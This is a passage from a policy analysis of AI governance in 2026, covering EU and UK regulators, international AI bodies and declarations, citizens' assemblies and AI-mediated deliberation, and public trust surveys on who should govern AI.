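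The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and require access to the model's source code. If a developer doesn't fix a problem, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it or change the amount.

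The office has almost no enforcement record to judge it by. The duties began in August 2025, but the power to fine began only in August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act 13 months after that law's duties took effect. The same interval, counted from August 2026, would put the first AI fine in September 2027.

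One advantage of a law is that it still binds companies that refuse to sign a voluntary code. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that the European Commission offers as a simple way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and can expect more questions about how it does so. A company that refused to sign the White House accord would not have to explain itself to anyone.

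The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it also promotes AI research and business in Europe, and only some of its staff examine frontier models. The AI Act also has two gaps that matter for power shifts. It exempts military uses, and it generally doesn't apply to models before they go on the market. A company could probably use a model for its own research for months before the office had any say.

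Threatening to withdraw a company's model from the European market would work badly if European firms couldn't replace the model. An aviation-style ban would have the same weakness.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain, by contrast, built expertise before writing any law. It founded the institute in November 2023 and gave it about £66 million a year, several times the budget of the American centre. This pays for more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models and published many of its methods and some results.

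Companies give the institute access voluntarily. In April 2024, five months after leading developers had promised at a summit in Britain to allow early testing, Politico reported that most of them still hadn't given the institute access before release. Cooperation improved later, partly because the institute's testers were good enough to find flaws that companies wanted to fix. That skill gives the institute influence, but how much depends on what the company wants to know. A company would be glad to learn that its model can help with a cyberattack, but it has much less reason to let a foreign government measure how far it is ahead of its competitors.

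In July 2024 the British government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Giving the institute legal powers might make companies more guarded with its staff, which is a reason to give those powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute as an expert tester.

### Who can compel, see, appeal and watch

| Overseer | Who can compel a company? | Who sees the evidence? | Who can appeal? | Who watches the overseer? |
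|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president and Commerce Department | They can, through export controls | Officials and partners they help choose | The company, on narrow grounds | Congress, if it investigates |
| US testing centre | Nobody | Its staff, if the company agrees | It gives no orders | The Commerce Department |
| California, under current law | The attorney general, through the courts | The public sees safety plans, and the state sees incident reports | The company | Courts, legislature and voters |
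| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Its staff and appointed experts | The company | EU courts, auditors and Parliament |
| UK institute | Nobody | Its staff, if the company agrees | It gives no orders | Ministers and Parliament |

The US government is the only one of these that has shut off a leading model for customers everywhere, and it also has the fewest rules. This may be partly a coincidence of who was in office. But the United States can do it because the companies are American, so allies that rely on them are exposed to decisions in Washington that they can't see or contest. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable, users in allied countries, such as hospitals in Germany, had no more right to object than users in Russia.

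Rights of appeal also favor companies, which can challenge an order they consider too strict, while members of the public can rarely challenge a decision not to act. In the European Union, a business that builds on an AI model can at least lodge a formal complaint about the model's developer with the AI Office.

Like older safety regulators, all these bodies look mainly for dangerous products rather than growing power. The European code of practice lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. California's plan comes closest to covering power because it would require companies to disclose how far they have automated AI research, which could help an overseer notice if one company is gaining a lead over the others.

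## International AI bodies in practice

When the US government cut off foreign users of Fable in June 2026, no international body could hear their complaint. That autumn, governments issued three separate appeals about frontier models within nine weeks. Several international bodies now deal with AI, but none can order a company or government to do anything, so their power depends on what they know, whom they can embarrass, and what their members could withhold.

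### The United Nations panel

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General held an open call and chose 40 candidates, no more than two from any country. The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

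Members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and every other country, including Britain and Saint Kitts and Nevis, has one. But some members have jobs in the industry, such as Silvio Savarese, who was Salesforce's chief scientist when he joined.

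Unlike the IPCC, the panel doesn't negotiate its text with governments, so delegates can't delete sentences they find politically inconvenient. But the text is easier to ignore because no government has endorsed it.

The United Nations panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so companies mostly make the decisions about safeguards, access and release. Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel warns that concentration could lead to regulatory capture, weaker democratic accountability and lost revenue for countries that tax labour. It adds that wider access to computing would reduce the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", a danger that may already be familiar to cloud customers outside the United States.

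The panel's mandate stops it from recommending policies, so it doesn't say who should be able to overrule an AI company. The report's language is also more tentative than some of the panel's members might like. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes a statement, apparently by the co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, that "concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power". The report says only that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture".

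A bigger limitation is that the panel reviews existing research and can't demand figures from companies. If one developer pulled far ahead using an unreleased model, the panel would probably learn of it after everyone else. It also publishes its main report only once a year. The July report put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, at 45%. By November, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though with the help of tools. Shorter briefs between reports help, and in November the panel published one on building countries' AI capacity.

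### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members and to companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel's report cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries present in Geneva had never before joined a discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The two groups may not match exactly, but the Dialogue seems to have reached many countries that other forums left out.

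Those countries mainly gained the chance to attend. The General Assembly designed the Dialogue to end in a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's first full annual report will inform the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs are then due to consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance, for a wider review of the Global Digital Compact. That is the first point at which the process could produce a text that governments have negotiated.

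### The network of testing institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founder. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Earlier that year, Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

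The network's main achievement is joint testing. In an exercise that Singapore's institute reported in 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English. A company in California might not have looked for this difference, and a single institute would have struggled to find enough competent speakers to test for it.

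Both of those models were available to download, so the institutes didn't need their developers' cooperation. Britain and the United States get early access to the best closed models through voluntary arrangements with the companies, but joining the network doesn't entitle Kenya to the same access. The network is therefore much better at spreading testing skills than knowledge of who is ahead.

Regional groups are forming too. A session summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* cites the AI Safety Network of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as a way for countries like Singapore and Malaysia to pool resources and use their markets as leverage.

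### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Tech Policy Press reports that China and 28 other countries founded the organization in mid-2026. China says it aims to share AI with poorer countries and align members' development plans, rules and technical standards.

The organisation is too new to have a record. It might get its members cheaper models and computing power than they could negotiate alone, which is more than the United Nations bodies have offered so far. But China would be both the main supplier and the leading member. A country that built its public services on Chinese models could end up as exposed to Beijing as American allies were to Washington in June.

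### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a short appeal with 18 other countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for three things:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation".
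- Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and help every region get access to trusted testing.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The last item is the most ambitious that any sizeable group of governments has endorsed. Convening states at a threshold resembles the trigger in MacAskill's convention, though without a pause in development. But the governments agreed only to "explore" it, and the text doesn't specify who would make testing mandatory.

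Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Komaitis put the number above 30 by mid-October. The original list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron included companies in the next attempt. On 9 November he hosted a meeting of about 50 people, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. Macron later gave totals of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

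Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, only Microsoft was on the early lists of signatories.

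The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The firmest commitment in it is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models they control, "including during training and internal use". The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover training or internal use. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal if only a company's staff knew how large its lead was.

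Other commitments are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already hosts assessors may not have to change anything. On serious incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The word "verification" was missing from the Canadian version. It appears once in the Dutch version, in a list of priorities, but nobody is assigned to do it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

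The September call included mandatory testing and had no company signatories, while the Paris Call had ten and included testing only where appropriate. Two documents aren't enough to prove that the companies weakened the text, but getting them to sign probably required some concessions.

### The Barbados summit

The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people, and that institutions created after the Second World War were not equipped for it. He asked governments to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and basic transparency requirements, according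 to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

This deadline isn't binding, because a Secretary-General can't require states to negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, with most of the year before the deadline still left. In late November the United Nations had not yet chosen his successor.

The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. No government appears to have committed money or chips to such a pool at the summit.

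If a region bought 10,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million, before any buildings or electricity. That would be plenty for running open models, testing them in local languages and training small ones for farming or health. But OpenAI used about 170 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, and if world capacity has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world has been adding the equivalent of 10,000 H100s roughly every two hours. The pool would make its members less dependent on others for everyday uses of AI, but it would do almost nothing to reduce their dependence for frontier AI. Most of the chips would also come from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls. The members would need to agree on who gets priority when demand exceeds supply.

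Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's AI models in an emergency. She said it should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The switch would protect Barbados from a model that misbehaved, but not from a supplier that withdrew its model, as happened in June.

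### Decisions and proposals

| Body or agreement | Decided | Only proposed | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | Nothing further | Two scientists each, but the US voted against the list |
| Global Dialogue | Meetings in 2026 and 2027 | Common understandings between governments | Open to both |
| Institute network | Joint tests and shared methods | Test results that all regions can compare and use | The US was a founder; China was not |
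| China's organisation | Founded by 29 countries | Aligned rules and standards | China only |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | A joint appeal | An institution for standards and verification | Neither, at launch |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises on shutdown, disclosure and whistleblowing | A mechanism for sharing incident reports | Neither |
| Barbados summit | A call for investment | A framework within a year; regional computing pools | Neither has agreed to be bound |

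### What countries without frontier companies have gained

International AI bodies have clearly gained influence over the agenda. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Finland and Norway, which together have about eleven million people, got their wording into most of the autumn's diplomacy. The Paris Call cites the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Barbados summit had heeded it too, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

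It is hard to find a case where international AI bodies changed what a leading company did. The closest is the shutdown promise in Paris, which companies can keep without showing anyone that the shutdown mechanism works. No country has gained a vote on a model's release, a right to inspect a company abroad, or a guarantee that it will keep its access to AI models.

### Acting without the United States or China

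Bella Wilkinson, a speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, argues that universal agreement is out of reach for now, but that coalitions can agree on a few priorities. Such a coalition could use access to its markets as leverage. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain that access. The nine countries that had signed by 10 November produce roughly a seventh of world output, enough for most companies to care about. The leading developer might care less, since the threat of losing access has the same weakness as an aviation-style ban.

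Control over supplies is probably a stronger source of leverage. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed both the September call and the Paris Call, and Japan, which makes essential chip materials, signed the Paris Call. Neither text mentions using this leverage. Using it would also risk retaliation, since ASML's machines contain American parts and the United States has used that fact to restrict their export.

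Countries could also build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that countries other than the United States and China could do this by pooling computing power and bringing their researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That figure includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return, so it makes the plan look more feasible than it is. The UN panel estimates that only 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters is outside the two leading countries, and the blueprint acknowledges that keeping up would take much more investment. Even a model some way behind the best would give its owners a fallback if a supplier cut them off.

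Smaller agreements are easier to reach. Three days after the Paris Call, Britain and Norway promised in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate more closely on computing, defence, AI security and international governance. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the standards there. A veto would matter less to a coalition that had already written the standards into its own purchasing rules and laws.

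## Experiments and surveys on giving the public a say

Governments and companies wrote all the agreements in the last section, and most of the people affected had no part in them. Researchers and governments have tried several ways to consult the public, from groups of about a hundred people who study one issue for months to online surveys of thousands. These methods can show what people want, and sometimes what they would want after hearing the arguments, but someone with power still has to act on the results.

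### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly usually starts with two lotteries. The organisers might write to 30,000 random addresses and get 1,000 volunteers. A computer then draws 100 of them so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members meet over several weekends, hear experts and campaigners from different sides, and discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator. At the end they vote, often by secret ballot, and publish their recommendations. Landemore (2023), a political theorist at Yale, cites an OECD count of nearly 600 cases.

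Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of the democracy organisation DemNext, explains in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that assembly members chosen by lot can't be re-elected, so they don't need campaign money and lobbyists have less to offer them.

The lotteries don't produce a perfectly representative sample. The second lottery can correct for age or region, but it draws only from volunteers, and people willing to spend weekends discussing politics may differ from those who aren't. A group of 100 is also small. If a country were evenly split on a question, a random group of that size would usually include between 40 and 60 supporters. A 55–45 vote is therefore weak evidence of public opinion, but chance can't easily explain an 87–13 vote.

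### Ireland and France

Irish voters put a near-total ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983, and for decades most politicians avoided the subject. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens with a judge as chair. After five weekends on abortion, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the ban as it stood. About 64% thought a woman should be able to have an abortion without giving a reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's report and backed repeal. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved repeal in a referendum.

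The assembly probably changed politicians' minds more than voters'. Polls had already found support for a looser law, and in an exit poll about three-quarters of voters said they hadn't changed their view in five years. Politicians, however, had lacked a safe way to raise the issue.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate began in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". They produced 149, and he immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half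 hours. In 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

The Irish and French assemblies seem to have had different results because of what happened afterwards, rather than the quality of the discussion. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* praises the French members for turning a distant target into concrete policies. The Irish assembly's main question needed a yes or no, and only a referendum could change the constitution, so voters made the final decision. In France, the follow-up depended on one man's promise, and airlines, carmakers and ministries had many chances to remove the parts they disliked.

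A referendum doesn't guarantee that an assembly's recommendations will be adopted either. Another Irish assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about women and the family. The government put two amendments to a vote in March 2024, with weaker wording on care than the assembly had recommended, and voters rejected both by large margins.

AI looks more like the French case. It raises dozens of connected questions, and the companies that would lose from the answers are far richer than any airline. An assembly on AI would have a better chance if it considered only one question and a law passed beforehand specified what would happen to its answer.

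### An AI mediator

Assemblies are slow and small, so researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes and ranks revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

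*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the original experiments, which had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the main results held in a sample that reflected the British population.

The AI's lead over people was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. The AI was also compared with mediators drawn from the participants rather than with professionals. Tessler and his co-workers put more weight on speed, since the system took seconds and people took minutes.

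The Habermas Machine's designers also have to make a political decision about how to combine people's preferences. Suppose four members of a group would score statement A 9 out of 10 and the fifth would score it 1, while all five would score statement B 6. A wins if the rule is to maximise the average score (7.4 against 6), but B wins if the rule is to protect the unhappiest person. An earlier version used scores like these, but people can exaggerate their scores to get their way, so the Habermas Machine uses rankings. Under most ranking rules A would win, because four of the five prefer it.

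In the experiments, the initial statements weighted minority views roughly in proportion to the minority's size, but the revised statements gave them more weight. Some people would call this a bias and others a safeguard, but either way participants should know about it, and someone other than the operator should be able to check it.

Critics also question whether discussion should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays an argument by Volpe that Habermas never meant discussion to be steered towards it. The objection matters for AI governance because people can reach consensus by making a statement vague. Workers and shareholders might all endorse "the gains from AI should be shared fairly" without agreeing on who gets what.

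Later projects have tried to include more people, but participants still have to find time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This removes most of the time and effort of taking part, but also the chance that someone will change their mind after listening to a neighbour. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such simulations for replacing real participation. Weinberg (2026), of the think tank Carnegie California, thinks democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation.

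Gardels writes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that California's Office of Data and Innovation has been running Engaged California, an AI-assisted public discussion about AI's effects on work and society.

### Rules for a model, written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a set of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to see what would happen if the public wrote one. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements, such as rules about fairness or honesty, and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Software grouped voters with similar opinions and looked for statements that every group supported. Researchers turned these into principles and trained a model on them, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI.

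About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic compared two models trained the same way, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate.

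That seems right, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and Anthropic's researchers decided which statements were duplicates and how to reword the rest. They might have got a similar improvement by adding a few sentences about impartiality to their own constitution.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. This was 80 times as many people as took part in the 2023 project, but they did not get to vote on the rules. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a handful of outside experts.

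### Whether anyone with power obeys

These projects tend to conflate three results that need separate evidence: people agree more, decisions improve, and someone powerful does what the public asked.

| Exercise | Did people agree more? | Did the decision improve? | Did anyone with power act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | A large majority formed | Depends on one's values | Yes, after a referendum |
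| French climate convention | Members agreed on 149 proposals | Hard to tell, as the law was weaker | In part |
| Habermas Machine | Yes | Not tested | No decision depended on it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | It found shared views but didn't test for change | Slightly, on measures of bias | Anthropic adopted one principle |

There is much stronger evidence that giving the public a say helps people agree than that it leads to better decisions. Tessler and colleagues describe an example from outside AI, in which patients, doctors and advocates criticised the American rules for allocating donated kidneys and helped to write new ones. They report that the new rules led to better health and a fairer allocation, though the process took 20 years. The experiment with the Habermas Machine could not show similar benefits, because its results were not binding on anyone.

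Companies that consult the public have a poor record of doing what it recommends. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 to test ways of consulting the public. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises the results as purely advisory and unconnected to the company's decisions about releasing models. Meta has held discussions with thousands of people in dozens of countries, on bullying in virtual reality and later on AI chatbots, but Landemore describes them as one-off pilots.

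Participants may not realise how little influence they have. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), 79% of participants believed that their contributions would be used appropriately. This figure measures their trust in the organisers, and nobody can check whether they were right until a policy comes out. If companies keep consulting people and ignoring their answers, that trust could turn into cynicism.

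DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that AI companies choose which questions to ask the public, and often leave out the most important ones. A company might ask whether its chatbot should discuss abortion, but not whether the company should automate its own research.

Cities have given citizens' assemblies more power than companies have. Paris has a permanent assembly, and in 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that assembly members had written. A company could give an assembly similar power in its charter, or at least promise to answer each recommendation in public, as Meta does for its Oversight Board.

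Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that people who want to democratise AI concentrate on deliberation and selection by lot, and neglect politics based on conflict between organised groups. The Irish case partly supports this. Campaigners had spent decades demanding a vote on abortion before the assembly met, and without them parliament might never have called one. For AI, unions and protest movements may have to supply the pressure, while an assembly works out what to ask for. That pressure will weaken if AI takes away workers' leverage, so these groups have a reason to use it early.

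### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has proposed involving the public on a much larger scale. Her plan of August 2026 has three tiers:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and must never do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
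3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

She would prefer to start with in-person assemblies but doubts there is time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month, more than any government can.

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, applied the idea to the speed of AI development. They note that on 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, yet the race went on. They think this is because neither companies nor governments trust their rivals to slow down too.

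They compare the race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but it escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare. The choice depends on trust. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a slowdown is worth 4 to a company if its rival also slows down and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 3 either way. If the company thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 2.4 on average, so it races. At 90%, slowing down is worth 3.6, so it slows down. Slowing down becomes the better choice above 75%.

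On this view, the companies need a way to check on one another and an observer that all sides trust, not someone to force them to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to let independent evaluators see inside their systems, and these evaluators could do some of the checking. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the evaluators' reports. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

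Global citizens' assemblies have some precedent. In 2021, an assembly of 100 people chosen by lot from around the world presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* reports that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed the launch of a permanent assembly in September 2024. Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) call for public deliberation across borders that feeds into official processes on AI in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

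### Mandate, manipulation and enforcement

Nobody has the authority to give a global assembly the mandate it would need. If an assembly of 1,000 members reflected the world's population, nearly 180 would come from India and about 40 from the United States. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but it would have 4% of the votes, compared with 52% in MacAskill's plan for a joint project. That distribution would be much fairer, but it would make the US government much less likely to listen to the assembly.

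Landemore concedes that a text based on input from whoever happens to use chatbots would have limited legitimacy. But she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this. Those generations still had the power to correct the mistake, whereas a bad early decision about AI could leave most people without that power.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which doesn't normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical problem. The question "How fast should AI develop?" involves both value judgments and technical ones. Members could decide in advance what chance of catastrophe would justify a pause, and technical evaluators could then judge whether a particular model's risk exceeded that limit.

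Manipulation is a problem at every stage. Even selection can go wrong, as it did in 2018, when Ireland's assembly had to drop seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. Governments could threaten members from their own countries, and whoever chose the expert witnesses could tilt the evidence. It would help if members voted by secret ballot and a mixed panel chose the witnesses.

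The AI systems themselves are harder to guard against. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She suggests using several models and recording where they disagree, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. Her August plan would therefore have AI companies collect and summarise the world's views, including views on whether those companies should slow down, which conflicts with her September plan.

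Enforcement is the weakest part of Landemore's proposal. She expects a global constitution for AI to bind countries only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and gradual pressure over decades. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint research or chip supplies. But the assembly would not control chip supplies, so governments would have to impose that penalty, and it would hurt the country leading in AI least.

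The stag hunt may also be the wrong model. Suppose that being the only one to race is worth 5 to a company rather than 3, because it would gain lasting power over everyone else. Racing is then the better choice whether its rival slows down (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). A witness can't fix this, because the company would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. The proposal therefore works only if companies race because they fear their rivals will, not because they want to win.

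A single legislature could test a smaller version. California, for example, could pass a law requiring that a citizens' assembly's answer on how much risk from self-improving AI is acceptable take effect unless legislators vote it down within 90 days. Politicians who opposed the answer would then have to reject it openly and could not let it lapse, as many of the French proposals did.

### Whom people trust to govern AI

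Surveys reach more people than assemblies but record first reactions. In the United States, those reactions favour stricter control. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. That proposal combined two pauses, so someone worried only about a data centre's electricity use might have supported it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that 41% of Americans expect federal regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expect it to go too far.

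People agree much less about who should regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted various governments to regulate its use. According to Stanford HAI, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Stanford HAI also reports that an average of 54% of people trust their own government to regulate AI, and that 81% do in Singapore.

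Li (2026) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China for *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. If either country dominated an international body, the other's public would therefore distrust it from the start. Chinese respondents may be careful about how they describe their own government, so the Chinese survey could overstate their trust in it.

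The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* sums up seven rounds of the group's Global Dialogues in 2025, which involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It claims that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

That claim probably misdescribes the data. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports, from the same research, that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* also gives a 30-point gap, from a round with 1,052 participants. The gap is large, but these are separate questions and someone could answer yes to both, so it doesn't show that 58% of people would rank a chatbot above a politician.

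The wording matters for other results too:

| What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you trust AI chatbots to act in your best interests? | 50–58% do, depending on the rounds |
| Do you trust AI companies to do what is right? | About 34% do |
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives? | 37–38% agree |

The survey questions here are paraphrased from the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* and *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. Respondents clearly distinguish between a chatbot and its maker, though some of the gap in trust may arise because the questions used different standards, "your best interests" and "what is right". Only family doctors and public research institutions scored higher than chatbots, but trusting chatbots, like trusting doctors, does not mean wanting them to govern. On the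 question closest to asking about government, more than 60% did not agree that AI would do better.

The sample also limits what the data can show. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, the project recruits through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so people without internet access are missing and regular users of technology are probably over-represented. Each round surveys about 1,000 people across 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country. With 15 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. The project reports that agreement with one question about how AI affects relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Small samples could explain part of that spread. The global averages and the changes between rounds are more reliable.

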